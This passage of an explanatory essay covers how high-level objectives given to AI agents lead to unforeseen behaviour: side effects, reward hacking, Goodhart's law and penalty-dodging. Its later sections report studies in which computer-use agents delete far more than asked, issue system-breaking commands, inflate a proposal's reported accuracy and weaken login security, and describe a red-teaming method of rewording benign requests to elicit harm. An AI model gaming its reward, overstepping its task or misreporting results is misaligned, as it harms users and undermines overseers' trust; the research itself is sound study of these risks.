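# Unanticipated behaviour from high-level AI objectives, and surprise as a sign of unsafe behaviour

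## Objectives, agents and what designers leave unsaid

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot, a program that books flights or even a thermostat. People usually set an agent's objective, and often they state only the result they want and leave the agent to work out how to get it. This saves labour, but the agent may reach the result in a way that nobody considered and nobody would have approved. Since people cannot list these ways in advance, one idea is to look for behaviour that surprises human observers, because their surprise might be a sign that something is wrong.

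### Objectives, plans and policies

Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls the usual way of building agents the "standard model", in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, traces this division to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as settled.

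An objective is whatever ranks outcomes for an agent. It may be a goal state, such as an empty desk, or a score, such as points in a game. It may also be a reward function, a formula that assigns a number to what happens at each step, or an instruction in ordinary words.

A plan is a course of action that an agent could take towards its objective. A policy is a broader rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation, either with certainty ("at a red light, stop") or with set probabilities ("in this position, castle seven times in ten"). Directions to the station are a plan, while a driver's habits are closer to a policy because they also cover junctions the driver has never seen.

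Optimisation is the search for the plan or policy that does best by the objective. Russell describes two common versions of it. Where every action has one certain result, the designer supplies a goal criterion and a cost function, and the system finds the cheapest sequence of actions that ends in a goal state. Where chance plays a part, the designer can use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The designer then supplies a reward function and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and the system learns a policy that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

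r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 7.29. In either version, a consequence that doesn't change the goal, the cost or the reward does not affect which plan or policy ranks highest.

### From dictated steps to a named result

A high-level objective specifies a result and leaves the means open. Suppose an owner wants a robot to clear a desk. The owner could dictate every movement: grip the blue folder, open the top drawer, lower the folder, let go. "Put the papers in the drawers" specifies the method but leaves the order of work open. "The desk must be empty by nine" specifies only the result. The difference is one of degree, since even dictated movements leave the strength of the grip to the robot, and "keep my office pleasant" would leave far more open than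 asking for an empty desk does.

People choose high-level objectives partly because writing detailed instructions is so laborious. In *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, Wolf-Brenner imagines a digital mouse in a maze that has three possible actions and can chain up to ten together. He puts the number of combinations at "well over 500", but if the order of the actions matters, there are 3 + 3² + … + 3¹⁰, or 88,572. Nobody would write instructions for all of those or check them all for problems, and a household robot has many more than three actions.

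The other attraction is that the agent may know better than its designer. In 1960 the best example was a checkers-playing program of the kind the mathematician Norbert Wiener described in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). It scored each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. From time to time it stopped playing and searched the record of past games for the weights that best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer could hardly have achieved that by dictating every move.

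Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, makes the same point about machines far more capable than any human. Such machines would be useful because they could find plans their programmers never imagined and shortcuts they never noticed. Soares calls that capability "a double-edged sword". It is also the source of the danger, so a designer who ruled out every unimagined plan would lose the reason for giving the machine the problem.

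### The robot and the desk

Suppose an owner tells a household robot "the desk must be empty by nine" and leaves the room. The robot has three plans. It can file everything in drawers in 10 minutes, stack it on a shelf in 3 minutes, or sweep it onto the floor in 10 seconds.

All three plans satisfy the instruction as worded. The owner supplied a goal criterion but no cost function, so the choice depends on whatever preference the robot's builders put in. If they told it to save time, the sweep is the best plan, because it takes one sixtieth as long as the drawers. A robot with no built-in preference for speed could also choose the sweep. If it starts at 8:58, that is the only plan it can finish before nine.

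The owner took a good deal for granted:

- The papers stay whole, dry and in an order that lets the owner find them again.
- The coffee mug and the laptop survive the move.
- Nobody trips over anything.
- Nothing goes into the bin or out of the room.
- The desk itself stays upright. Tipping it over would empty it.
- The owner can put things back at five past nine. A robot that stood guard over the bare surface would be no help.

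A human assistant would need none of this spelled out, and the list could go on for pages. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the same difficulty with a similar robot, which cleans an office and knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might instead short out an electrical socket or damage a wall. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. They argue that an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may amount to indifference about the rest of it.

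Damage of this kind is a side effect, because the robot does empty the desk but causes harm elsewhere. In reward hacking, also called specification gaming, an agent instead scores well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes, which could disable its own vision so that it finds none. Similarly, if the desk robot's reward came from a camera pointed at the desk, the robot could cover the lens with a sheet of white paper.

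The desk example illustrates two claims. The first is that high-level objectives allow unwanted behaviour that nobody foresaw, because a search through the available plans includes plans that no designer pictured. The second is that behaviour which surprises a human is more likely to be unsafe, so surprise can serve as a sign of danger if someone can measure it, for instance by how low a probability a person had assigned to the agent's action beforehand. An owner who comes back to find papers all over the floor is surprised and has reason for alarm, but it is harder to say whether surprise and danger go together in general.

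### Wiener, Russell and Bostrom on the wrong purpose

The claim that high-level objectives can lead to unanticipated behaviour is at least as old as the checkers program. Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, used the program as a counterexample to a belief of his day that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, and that a machine must therefore always remain subject to its maker. Players who had faced the program reported that it showed originality and that its tactics "may be quite unforeseen".

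He illustrated what could go wrong with examples from industry, war and fairy tales. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and a huge stock of unsalable bottles bankrupts him before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. A learning machine trained on a war game wins on points at the cost of national survival, because the game's rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son.

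Wiener warned from these cases that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Later quotations tend to shorten his condition that the warning applies to a machine with which we cannot efficiently interfere once it has started, because it acts so fast and irrevocably that we lack the data to step in before it has finished. Someone closely watching a slow machine can correct a wrong purpose before it becomes more than a nuisance, but the desk owner would have only ten seconds to intervene, even from the doorway.

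Wiener's cases also differ in kind. The factory made bottles, as everyone expected, and the owner's trouble came from having too many of them, not from any ingenious method. The checkers machine used methods its programmer had not thought of, and the £200 in Jacobs's story came in a way that the man who wished for it had never imagined. The modern claim combines an incomplete purpose with an inventive search for ways to fulfil it.

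Russell gave the warning its best-known illustration, the Greek myth of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that his food did too. In a set of slides, Russell puts Wiener's sentence next to King Midas, under the words "value misalignment". An article from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technology, quotes him describing a robot that brilliantly pursues the wrong objective as "the old King Midas problem". In the article's household example, someone asks a robot for a tasty, high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat. The robot cooks the cat, because nobody had told it that the cat was worth more as a pet than as food.

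*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* makes a stronger claim. Russell argues that a designer can state the objective completely in an artificial setting such as a simulated chessboard, but has very little chance of doing so elsewhere. His clearest example is the software that selects what users see on social media, which designers typically instruct to maximise clicks. Russell argues that these algorithms will learn to make users more predictable, because predictable people are easier to supply with things they click on. He suggests more cautiously that this effect may contribute to polarisation.

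In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it "perverse instantiation" when an AI satisfies its final goal in a way that, as Wolf-Brenner quotes him, "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal". In his example, an AI with the goal of making humans smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins.

Soares accepts that a machine clever enough to do this would also know that nobody meant it, but argues that this doesn't help, because an agent can understand a purpose without acting on it. Humans know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they still use contraceptives. The argument is convincing for an agent whose objective is a fixed formula. It is less convincing for an agent that takes instructions in words, because its designers can make working out what the speaker meant part of the task.

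### Unanticipated is not the same as unsafe

Bostrom's definition depends on the word "intentions", which Wolf-Brenner finds too vague. People use AI largely to get solutions they have not thought of, and so cannot have intended. Read strictly, the definition would make most of what an AI discovers perverse, including its best work. A defender of Bostrom could answer that going beyond an intention does not violate it. The programmers never intended any particular way of producing a smile, but paralysis plainly goes against something they cared about. That answer seems right, but it implies that being unanticipated and violating an intention are separate properties. Wolf-Brenner suspects that people discussing the subject conflate "unintended" with "unanticipated".

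The terms "unanticipated" and "unsafe" are clearer than "unintended". Unanticipated behaviour is behaviour that the designers did not consider when they set the objective. Unsafe behaviour is behaviour with harmful results that the designers would have ruled out had they thought of it. There are cases of behaviour that is only unanticipated, only unsafe, both, and neither.

When the desk robot files the papers in the drawers the way its owner pictured, its behaviour is anticipated and safe. Most of what a useful machine does is like this.

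Anticipated behaviour can also be unsafe. Suppose the designer of the cleaning robot foresees the broken vase and adds a penalty to prevent it, but sets the penalty too low. The robot will still knock the vase over whenever the time saved is worth more than the penalty.

The standard example of behaviour that was unanticipated but safe is a legal, harmless move in the board game Go. AlphaGo, a program built by the company DeepMind, won four of its five games against the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game stunned him and, according to Wolf-Brenner, surprised the program's creators even more. AlphaGo had calculated a probability of one in 10,000 that a human would play the move.

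If the owner never imagined the sweep onto the floor, it is both unanticipated and unsafe. The owner would have forbidden it at once if they had thought of it.

Some definitions in the field combine harm and surprise. Amodei and colleagues describe an accident as a case in which a system built for some task "produced harmful and unexpected results". This suits a study of accidents, but researchers cannot use it to test whether surprise is a sign of danger, because it makes every accident surprising. A test has to include surprising moves that did no harm, like AlphaGo's, and harms that somebody predicted, like the vase. Surprise is a useful sign only if unsafe behaviour is more common among surprising behaviour than among expected behaviour.

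## Why a high-level objective admits behaviour nobody anticipated

The argument that a high-level objective can lead an agent to behaviour nobody foresaw, and nobody would want, has four premises:

1. The objective fixes only a few features of the outcome.
2. Designers imagine only a few of the plans open to the agent, and mostly plans they would like.
3. The agent ranks plans by the objective alone.
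4. The plans that score highest tend to be extreme in whatever the objective leaves out.

If an objective specifies little and its designers imagine few ways of meeting it, nobody will have examined some of the plans that satisfy it. The ranking of plans, and its tendency to favour extremes, would explain why an agent picks one of those plans over the one its designers had in mind.

### Many outcomes satisfy one instruction

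Suppose ten yes-or-no questions describe the office after the robot has finished. One is whether the desk is empty, and the other nine are about things the owner took for granted, such as whether the papers are dry and whether the laptop is undamaged.

Ten such questions allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of answers. "The desk must be empty by nine" fixes one answer, which leaves 512. Of these, one leaves the other nine features as they were, nine change a single feature, and 502 change two or more. If the owner adds "and don't break the laptop", 256 outcomes remain. Each further condition halves the number again, so the owner has to specify all nine features to leave only one outcome.

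A real office has far more than ten features, and most of them come in degrees. In *Unforeseen maximum*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no simple formula will cover everything people value. He compares looking for one to looking for a 1,000-byte program that reproduces the text of *Hamlet*.

However, counting outcomes doesn't establish how likely each one is. The blog post *counting arguments and ai* compares such arguments to those of creationists, who calculate the odds of a complex organism arising all at once and ignore the selection that builds it up in small steps. Most things in an office stay as they are unless something disturbs them. If the robot has a 5% chance of upsetting each of the nine features, independently of the others, it leaves all nine alone with probability 0.95⁹, or about 63%. This good outcome is only one of 512, but its probability would be 1 in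 512 only if the robot had a 50% chance of upsetting each feature.

This objection defeats any argument that rests on the count alone, but the instruction still permits 511 outcomes in which something else has changed. Whether the agent brings about one of them depends on how it chooses.

### Plans that designers fail to imagine

Yudkowsky's term "unforeseen maximum" describes a designer who has looked for the best plan in too small a set. Let U be the score under the stated objective and V the designer's own standard of what is good. The designer considers several plans and finds that one of them, π₁, has the highest U. Since π₁ also does well on V, the designer concludes that an agent built to maximise U will do something good. But the agent searches a larger set of plans, which includes a plan π₀ that the designer never considered:

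U(π₀) > U(π₁), but V(π₀) < V(π₁)

For a desk-clearing robot that scores points for speed, π₁ could be filing the papers in the drawers and π₀ could be sweeping them onto the floor.

Yudkowsky's example comes from a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who directed the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, proposed that the best and most moral goal for an AI was to maximise how much its compression of sensory data improves over time. Compressing data means finding a shorter description from which one can recover the original. A table of a planet's positions may fill many pages, but anyone who knows the law of motion and the starting point can recompute it from a few lines. Schmidhuber therefore expected an AI with this goal to do science, and he also expected it to make art.

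In the question period Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would do better by building a device that encrypts very regular streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. The following numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the device would earn its score:

- The device encrypts a million zeros with a secret key. The result looks like random noise, so the AI needs about a million bits to store it.
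- The device reveals the key, which is 256 bits long.
- The AI can now store the same data as "a million zeros, encrypted with this key", which might take 1,000 bits. It has gained 999,000 bits of compression.
- The device chooses a new key and starts again.

A machine could easily go through this cycle every second, whereas no scientist discovers laws of motion that often. The short description of the data existed from the start, and the AI scores only because it can't find that description without the key, so it learns nothing about the world outside the device.

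In Yudkowsky's account, Schmidhuber had picked "do art and science" as the best plan he considered, both by the proposed goal and by his own standard. The device scores much higher on the goal but much lower on his standard. Nobody has built such an AI, so the case is evidence of a gap in the proposal rather than of how a machine behaves. Schmidhuber has kept working with the idea in a more modest role. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) uses expected gains in compression to identify which tasks or data are likely to allow further progress.

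Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative*, an article in an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, offers several guesses about why a designer would overlook the device. One is that people search for plans they would like. Someone with a stuck jar doesn't think of opening it with dynamite, because the idea would be useless to them. The article raises a good objection, that chess players manage to find the moves their opponents would most like to make. It answers that seeing a problem from another point of view takes deliberate effort, and that people do it best with motives they know from other people, such as wanting to win, rather than motives their ancestors never had to deal with, such as wanting as many tiny smiling faces as possible.

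Another guess is that people confuse a plan that helps achieve the goal with the best plan for achieving it. Making people happy does produce more smiles than doing nothing, but a designer who stops there has not shown that it produces more smiles than every other option. Arbital adds that people sometimes picture the agent pursuing its goal like a hobby, satisfied with a few smiles before turning to something else.

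This premise has the weakest evidence. The article describes its own explanations as psychologising and reports no experiments. Its examples are proposals that critics chose because they thought the proposals had failed, so the examples can't show how often designers make the mistake. Designers also don't have to rely on their own imagination, because they can ask colleagues to look for loopholes, run the agent in a simulation, or have it list its plans before it acts. An owner who knew that the robot was in a hurry might well predict the sweep.

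A careful designer could foresee every plan if an agent had only three to consider. It is more plausible that the designer would miss some if the agent searches through millions of plans, and more plausible still if the number grows after testing. Yudkowsky calls the problem of new plans becoming available after testing a "context disaster". For example, a robot with an arm too weak to push a laptop might pass every test in the office and then receive a stronger arm that can push one.

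### Ranking by the objective alone

The owner would rank the drawers first, the shelf second and the floor last. A robot that prefers speed has the opposite ranking.

Without that preference, all three plans would tie, so the third premise alone only makes the robot indifferent to the mess. Engineers commonly break such ties by penalising time, energy or wear, and few of them would expect such a penalty to make the robot throw things on the floor.

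The natural remedy is to forbid the robot from putting things on the floor. It then takes its next-ranked plan, which might be to sweep everything onto the chair or into the bin. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this pattern with a story in which programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a 100-point penalty for doing so. The AI turns to cocaine, then to research on a drug that the penalties do not cover. After further penalties, it plans to have a separate machine administer the heroin, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign so that people will take the drug voluntarily.

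*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains the pattern. The AI attempted the forbidden behaviour because it scored well, and very similar behaviour is likely to score well too. Each penalty lowers the score of the plans it covers but doesn't change how the other plans rank against each other.

Arbital limits the claim to agents that search for plans by their consequences, in domains where nobody can check every possibility or define a good result exactly. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none plays the same role. Chess has too many positions to check, but the rules define checkmate exactly, so programmers don't need an endless list of wins that shouldn't count. Clearing an office also involves too many possibilities to check, and success can't be defined as exactly as checkmate.

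A commenter on the article named Paul objects that the problem applies mainly to one kind of design. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build a powerful system to maximise some quantity minus a list of penalties, because such a design "looks totally doomed". The article's author replies that other designs will probably also maximise something over a large set of plans at some point. They disagree about which agents people will build, but both accept that an agent that ranks plans by an explicit formula will find ways around the penalties.

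### The pull towards extremes

If several plans tied and the robot, indifferent to the mess, chose among them at random, the owner would sometimes be lucky and find the papers in the drawers. But according to the fourth premise, the choice is usually not random, because the highest scores tend to come with extreme values of the features that nobody mentioned. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky gives the problem that name because the best-scoring plan lies at an edge of the set of possible plans. He credits Russell with observing that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extremes.

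A designer who is thinking of people might give an AI the goal of producing as many smiling faces as possible. The objective doesn't specify a size, and a fixed amount of matter yields more faces if each one is smaller. Halving a face's height, width and depth makes room for eight times as many. The AI therefore scores highest by making the smallest objects that still count as smiling faces.

Even an objective that the agent can satisfy completely can lead to this kind of behaviour. Yudkowsky uses the example of the sorcerer's apprentice, here an agent told to fill a cauldron. If its score rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, so it floods the workplace. Suppose instead that it scores 1 for at least four buckets and 0 for anything less. Water beyond four buckets no longer raises the score, but the agent still tries to make a score of 1 as probable as it can.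 Four buckets might leave a 0.1% chance of failure, perhaps because someone could tip out the water. If building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron reduces that to 0.01%, the agent builds them. A desk robot with the same kind of objective might lock the office door to keep anyone from putting things back.

The designer could go further and have the agent accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success. Four buckets would then be acceptable, but so would flooding the room. Yudkowsky points out that another part of the agent could decide between them, such as a routine that proposes plans and ranks those that take up the least disk space highest. This version of the argument is weaker. Such a routine could just as well select the four buckets, so the argument shows that the agent might still flood the room but gives no reason to expect that it will.

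The premise also requires a link between the score and the feature in question. The desk robot neglects the order of the papers because keeping them in order takes time, but it leaves the colour of the walls alone because repainting them would not save any. Pursuing an objective damages features that compete with it for a resource such as time, and two theorems describe when this happens.

### Omitted attributes that compete for resources

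*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a world with L attributes that a person values, where more of each is always better. The person gives a robot an objective that counts only J of them, with J smaller than L. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so once those are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another.

The first theorem is that if an optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. The proof is short. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts. This would increase its score, so it would not have settled yet. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since the lowest possible value of an attribute might be harmless.

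The second theorem gives two conditions under which the robot will eventually bring the person's value below any given level, however low, whichever attributes the objective counts. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact. Second, the omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough.

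Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and overall value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers may add up to at most 100. The objective counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with low revenue and engagement and high diversity and well-being, and trades them off evenly:

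| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score on the objective | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Overall value rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.1, below its starting point. The score on the objective rises throughout, so designers who watched only that score would see steady progress. The loss is modest here because diversity and well-being stop at zero. Losses can be unlimited only if some attribute can keep falling. That doesn't describe an office well, since the worst case there is ruined papers and a broken laptop.

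The theorems assume that the robot keeps optimising, that every attribute competes with the others, and that nobody changes the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the outcome can be better when these assumptions are relaxed. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitable objective ensures that whatever raises the robot's score also benefits the person, though it is hard to hold a large and unknown set of attributes constant. Improvement is also possible if the person can revise the objective at regular intervals, provided that the robot wastes no resources, the person chooses the attributes that currently matter most, and the robot changes the world slowly compared with the person's reactions. Wiener had set a similar condition on speed when he warned about machines too fast to interrupt.

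### When more optimisation begins to hurt

The rise and fall in the table is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. A common wording is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why this happens to agents that learn from rewards, and why it often doesn't.

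A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. All the possible points form a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction through the solid, so there is an angle between the true reward and the proxy, which is the reward the designer wrote down. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the policy starts inside the solid and the angle is less than 90 degrees, the true reward also rises until the policy reaches a face. The policy then has to move along the face, and the movement that improves the proxy may reduce the true reward.

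A two-variable example shows how optimizing a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. Let s be the desk robot's speed and c its care, neither below zero. The true reward is s + c, but the proxy is 3s + c because the designer put too much weight on speed. The robot's abilities limit it to 2s + c ≤ 7. Starting from zero, the steepest way up the proxy adds three units of speed for each unit of care, and the robot reaches the limit at s = 3 and c = 1. The proxy is then 10 and the true reward is 4. Beyond this point, each extra unit of speed requires giving up two units of care, which adds 1 to the proxy and subtracts 1 from the true reward. The robot ends at s = 3.5 and c = 0, with a proxy of 10.5 and a true reward of 3.5.

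Karwowski and colleagues looked for this drop in small simulated environments, such as grids and a path along a cliff. In each, they generated a random true reward and blended it with a second random reward to make proxies at various distances from the true one. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest, optimising the proxy fully did no worse than stopping earlier. The figure can't serve as an estimate for real tasks, because people don't choose reward functions at random, but it counts against the idea that optimising an imperfect objective always ends badly.

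They also derived a rule for when to stop training. The designer estimates the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and ends training when the proxy's gain per unit of change in the policy falls below a threshold that depends on that angle. The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule is no longer guaranteed to prevent the drop.

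A small error in the reward can ruin the result. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a small reward for an intermediate step that is useful only because it leads to the goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward, but the agent then spends a very long time in a state that gives little reward. Staying at the intermediate step gives a higher average, so an agent that maximises the average never goes on to the goal. Similarly, a desk robot that gets a small reward for every second it holds papers could keep holding them and never put them away.

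*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which a measure can differ from a goal. In the mildest, the measure contains random error. If the goal and the error vary equally and both follow a normal distribution, a plan that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better, so choosing the higher score still helps. The "extremal" case is closer to the fourth premise, because a high score takes the agent to conditions in which the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The designer may have fitted a simple rule to a narrow range of observations, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as the relationship between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

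Suppose the owner has watched many assistants clear desks in 5 to 15 minutes, and the faster ones were also tidier because they knew where everything went. Speed is a good measure of tidiness within that range, but clearing a desk in 10 seconds suggests that the assistant didn't put anything away in the drawers.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises recent mathematical results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka on when the extremal case becomes harmful. Optimisation remains useful if very good outcomes are more common than very large errors in the measure. If very large errors are more common, the highest scores come mainly from errors, and further optimisation can make the true result worse. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a designer's measure can go wrong in so many ways. They also say that nobody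 can determine in advance which case applies, so their view of the default is a judgement. It does not follow from the theorems, which cover only certain families of distributions.

### Agents that miss their objective or fill its gaps

So far the argument has assumed an agent that really does maximise its stated objective. For a planner that compares three plans and takes the fastest, the assumption is fair. Many modern agents instead acquire their behaviour through training, and Maier and colleagues give the name "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" to the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. They define it exactly: of all possible functions, the trained model must be one that does best by the objective across the whole range of situations it will meet in use. Three kinds of error stand in the way:

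- Approximation error arises because a model of limited size can't represent every function.
- Estimation error arises because training uses a finite sample of situations in place of the real range.
- Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best model.

The assumption holds only if all three errors are zero, and in practice none of them is.

This weakens the third premise, and the fourth along with it. If a trained robot doesn't rank plans by its objective, nobody can deduce from the objective that the robot will sweep the papers onto the floor. Training might have left it with a habit of using drawers, and it might never discover that sweeping the papers onto the floor is faster.

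Maier and colleagues treat the errors as a second source of divergence, on top of any fault in the objective itself. One of their examples is a vision model that learns to recognise insects from natural photographs and may fail when the background is unusual, because it has associated foliage with insects. Similarly, a robot trained only in offices with drawers on the left might put the papers into whatever stands on the left, including a paper shredder, even if its objective were perfect. If the objection is right, unanticipated behaviour is therefore harder to predict from the objective, but no less common. The objection does weaken the claim that such behaviour will be extreme, since an agent that only roughly pursues a score may stop well short of the maximum.

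An agent that understands what people mean poses a more serious challenge. Yudkowsky and Soares both answer that an agent can understand a purpose without acting on it. Yudkowsky bases this answer on the orthogonality thesis, the view that an agent can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. The answer does not cover an agent whose designers have managed to give it the objective of doing what the speaker meant.

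The first premise is much weaker for such an agent. From "The desk must be empty by nine", the robot would infer that the owner also wants dry papers and a working laptop, so the instruction would fix more than one feature out of ten. The sweep would then score badly on the robot's own objective.

Two difficulties remain. First, the agent must learn to follow intentions, usually from human judgements of its behaviour, and those judgements are again a finite sample and an imperfect measure. An agent that maximised its judges' approval would recreate the original problem, with approval as the objective. Second, people don't have intentions about every case. The owner may never have thought about whether an old envelope with a phone number on it is rubbish, in which case there is no intention for the robot to recover. It could ask, if the owner is available, or put the envelope in a drawer,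 where a mistake would be easy to correct.

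## Unanticipated behaviour in language-model agents

Developers train a language model to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, then train it further to follow instructions. In a language-model agent, the model reads a request, writes an action such as a mouse click or a command, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it signals that the task is finished. The model has learned everyday facts from its training text, such as that papers belong in drawers and that laptops break when they fall. A language-model agent might therefore avoid sweeping the papers onto the floor or pushing the laptop off the desk, even if its instructions mention neither.

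Suppose the desk robot runs on a language model and still does something its owner hates. There are three possible explanations:

- Misunderstanding: it took "empty" to mean that the owner was moving out, and threw everything away.
- Carelessness: it knew that the owner wanted to keep the papers, but never checked whether the box it put them in was the recycling box.
- Exploitation: it knew that the owner wanted a usable desk, but covered the camera that checks the desk because that was easier than clearing it.

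Only exploitation requires the robot to discover a new route. A robot that misunderstands or doesn't look can cause harm by taking the most obvious one. Clearer wording should correct a misunderstanding, and a reminder may prevent carelessness, but neither tells an agent anything new if it already knows what its owner wants.

### Harm from ordinary requests

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested computer-use agents, which operate an ordinary desktop computer with its mouse and keyboard. They use the term "blind goal-directedness" for a tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of feasibility, safety, reliability or context. They wrote 90 tasks, 30 for each of three patterns:

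- Harm that appears only in context. A user asks the agent to copy the text of a file into a comment on someone's post, and the file contains a death threat.
- Ambiguity. A user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and the agent may pick one by its name and delete every file.
- Contradictory or impossible goals. A user asks the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

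Nine models attempted the tasks on a simulated computer, with at most 15 steps for each task. Another language model, o4-mini, used each agent's reasoning and actions and a note on what to look for to judge whether the agent had shown an intention to pursue the goal blindly, and whether it had fully carried that intention out. On average, the agents showed the intention in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried it out in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 showed it least often, in 63.3% of tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, in 95.5%. Two small models carried out their intentions in only about a fifth of tasks, which Shayegani and colleagues attribute to a lack of skill.

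These figures do not estimate how often agents misbehave in everyday use. Shayegani and colleagues tested draft tasks on several agents and dropped the tasks that did not reliably produce the behaviour, which raised the rates. The judge also slightly overcounted misbehaviour. When three of the researchers labelled 48 runs by hand, the judge agreed with them about intentions in 93.75% of cases and identified every run they had flagged. But about one in 11 of its positive verdicts was wrong, and for contradictory or impossible tasks, three in ten were wrong.

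In most of these tasks, the agent did harm in the obvious way. An agent that pasted the death threat into the comment, for example, did exactly what the user said. But some agents did harm in less obvious ways. When asked for 20,000 GB of swap space (disk space used as extra memory), agents failed to create it through the normal settings window, and some then used more powerful commands that left the computer unable to start. In another task, a user wanted the agent to make sure a proposal would be accepted. The agent deleted the section on weaknesses and inflated the reported accuracy, which the user may well not have had in mind.

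Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, asked how small a change of wording could lead an agent to cause harm while carrying out a harmless request. They began with 66 tasks from OSWorld, a public collection of computer tasks. For each task, a language model proposed a harm that could plausibly occur along the way and slightly reworded the request to make that harm more likely without asking for it. Other models checked that the new request was still realistic and innocent. If the agent completed the task safely, their program used the run to reword the request again, up to ten times.

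One of these tasks was to set up a remote-login account with limited rights. After a small change to the task's wording, the agent changed the login settings for the whole computer, which made the system easier to attack.

To make sure that the new wording was responsible, Jones and colleagues first ran each original task five times and set aside any in which the agent did harm. That left 58 of the 66 tasks for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 56 for Operator, an agent from OpenAI, which implies that even the original requests had led to harm in eight and ten tasks. In the remaining tasks, they started from several reworded requests for each and counted how many eventually led to harm:

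| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (sample of 120 requests) | 85.0% | 86.7% |

For Haiku, about one starting request in ten led to harm that the automatic evaluator rated high or critical.

Human review lowers these numbers somewhat, since three researchers confirmed 79.5% of the harmful verdicts they checked. The rates also measure how often a persistent search finds a wording that leads to harmful behaviour, rather than how often a user would come across one by chance. Between 69% and 86% of the successes needed at least one revision of the first reworded request.

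The weakness also appears in agents that the search did not target. Jones and colleagues ran 117 human-verified wordings three times each on seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the wordings caused harm at least once. Vague requests to clean up, similar to "Clear the desk", repeatedly caused harm because agents deleted far more than the user wanted.

Jones and colleagues exclude simple slips, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save". They count only cases where the agent makes a coordinated effort towards the harmful result, which they identify mainly from the reasoning it writes down before acting. In the login example, the agent deliberately changed the whole system because it mistakenly thought the task required it.

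### How far a reminder to be careful helps

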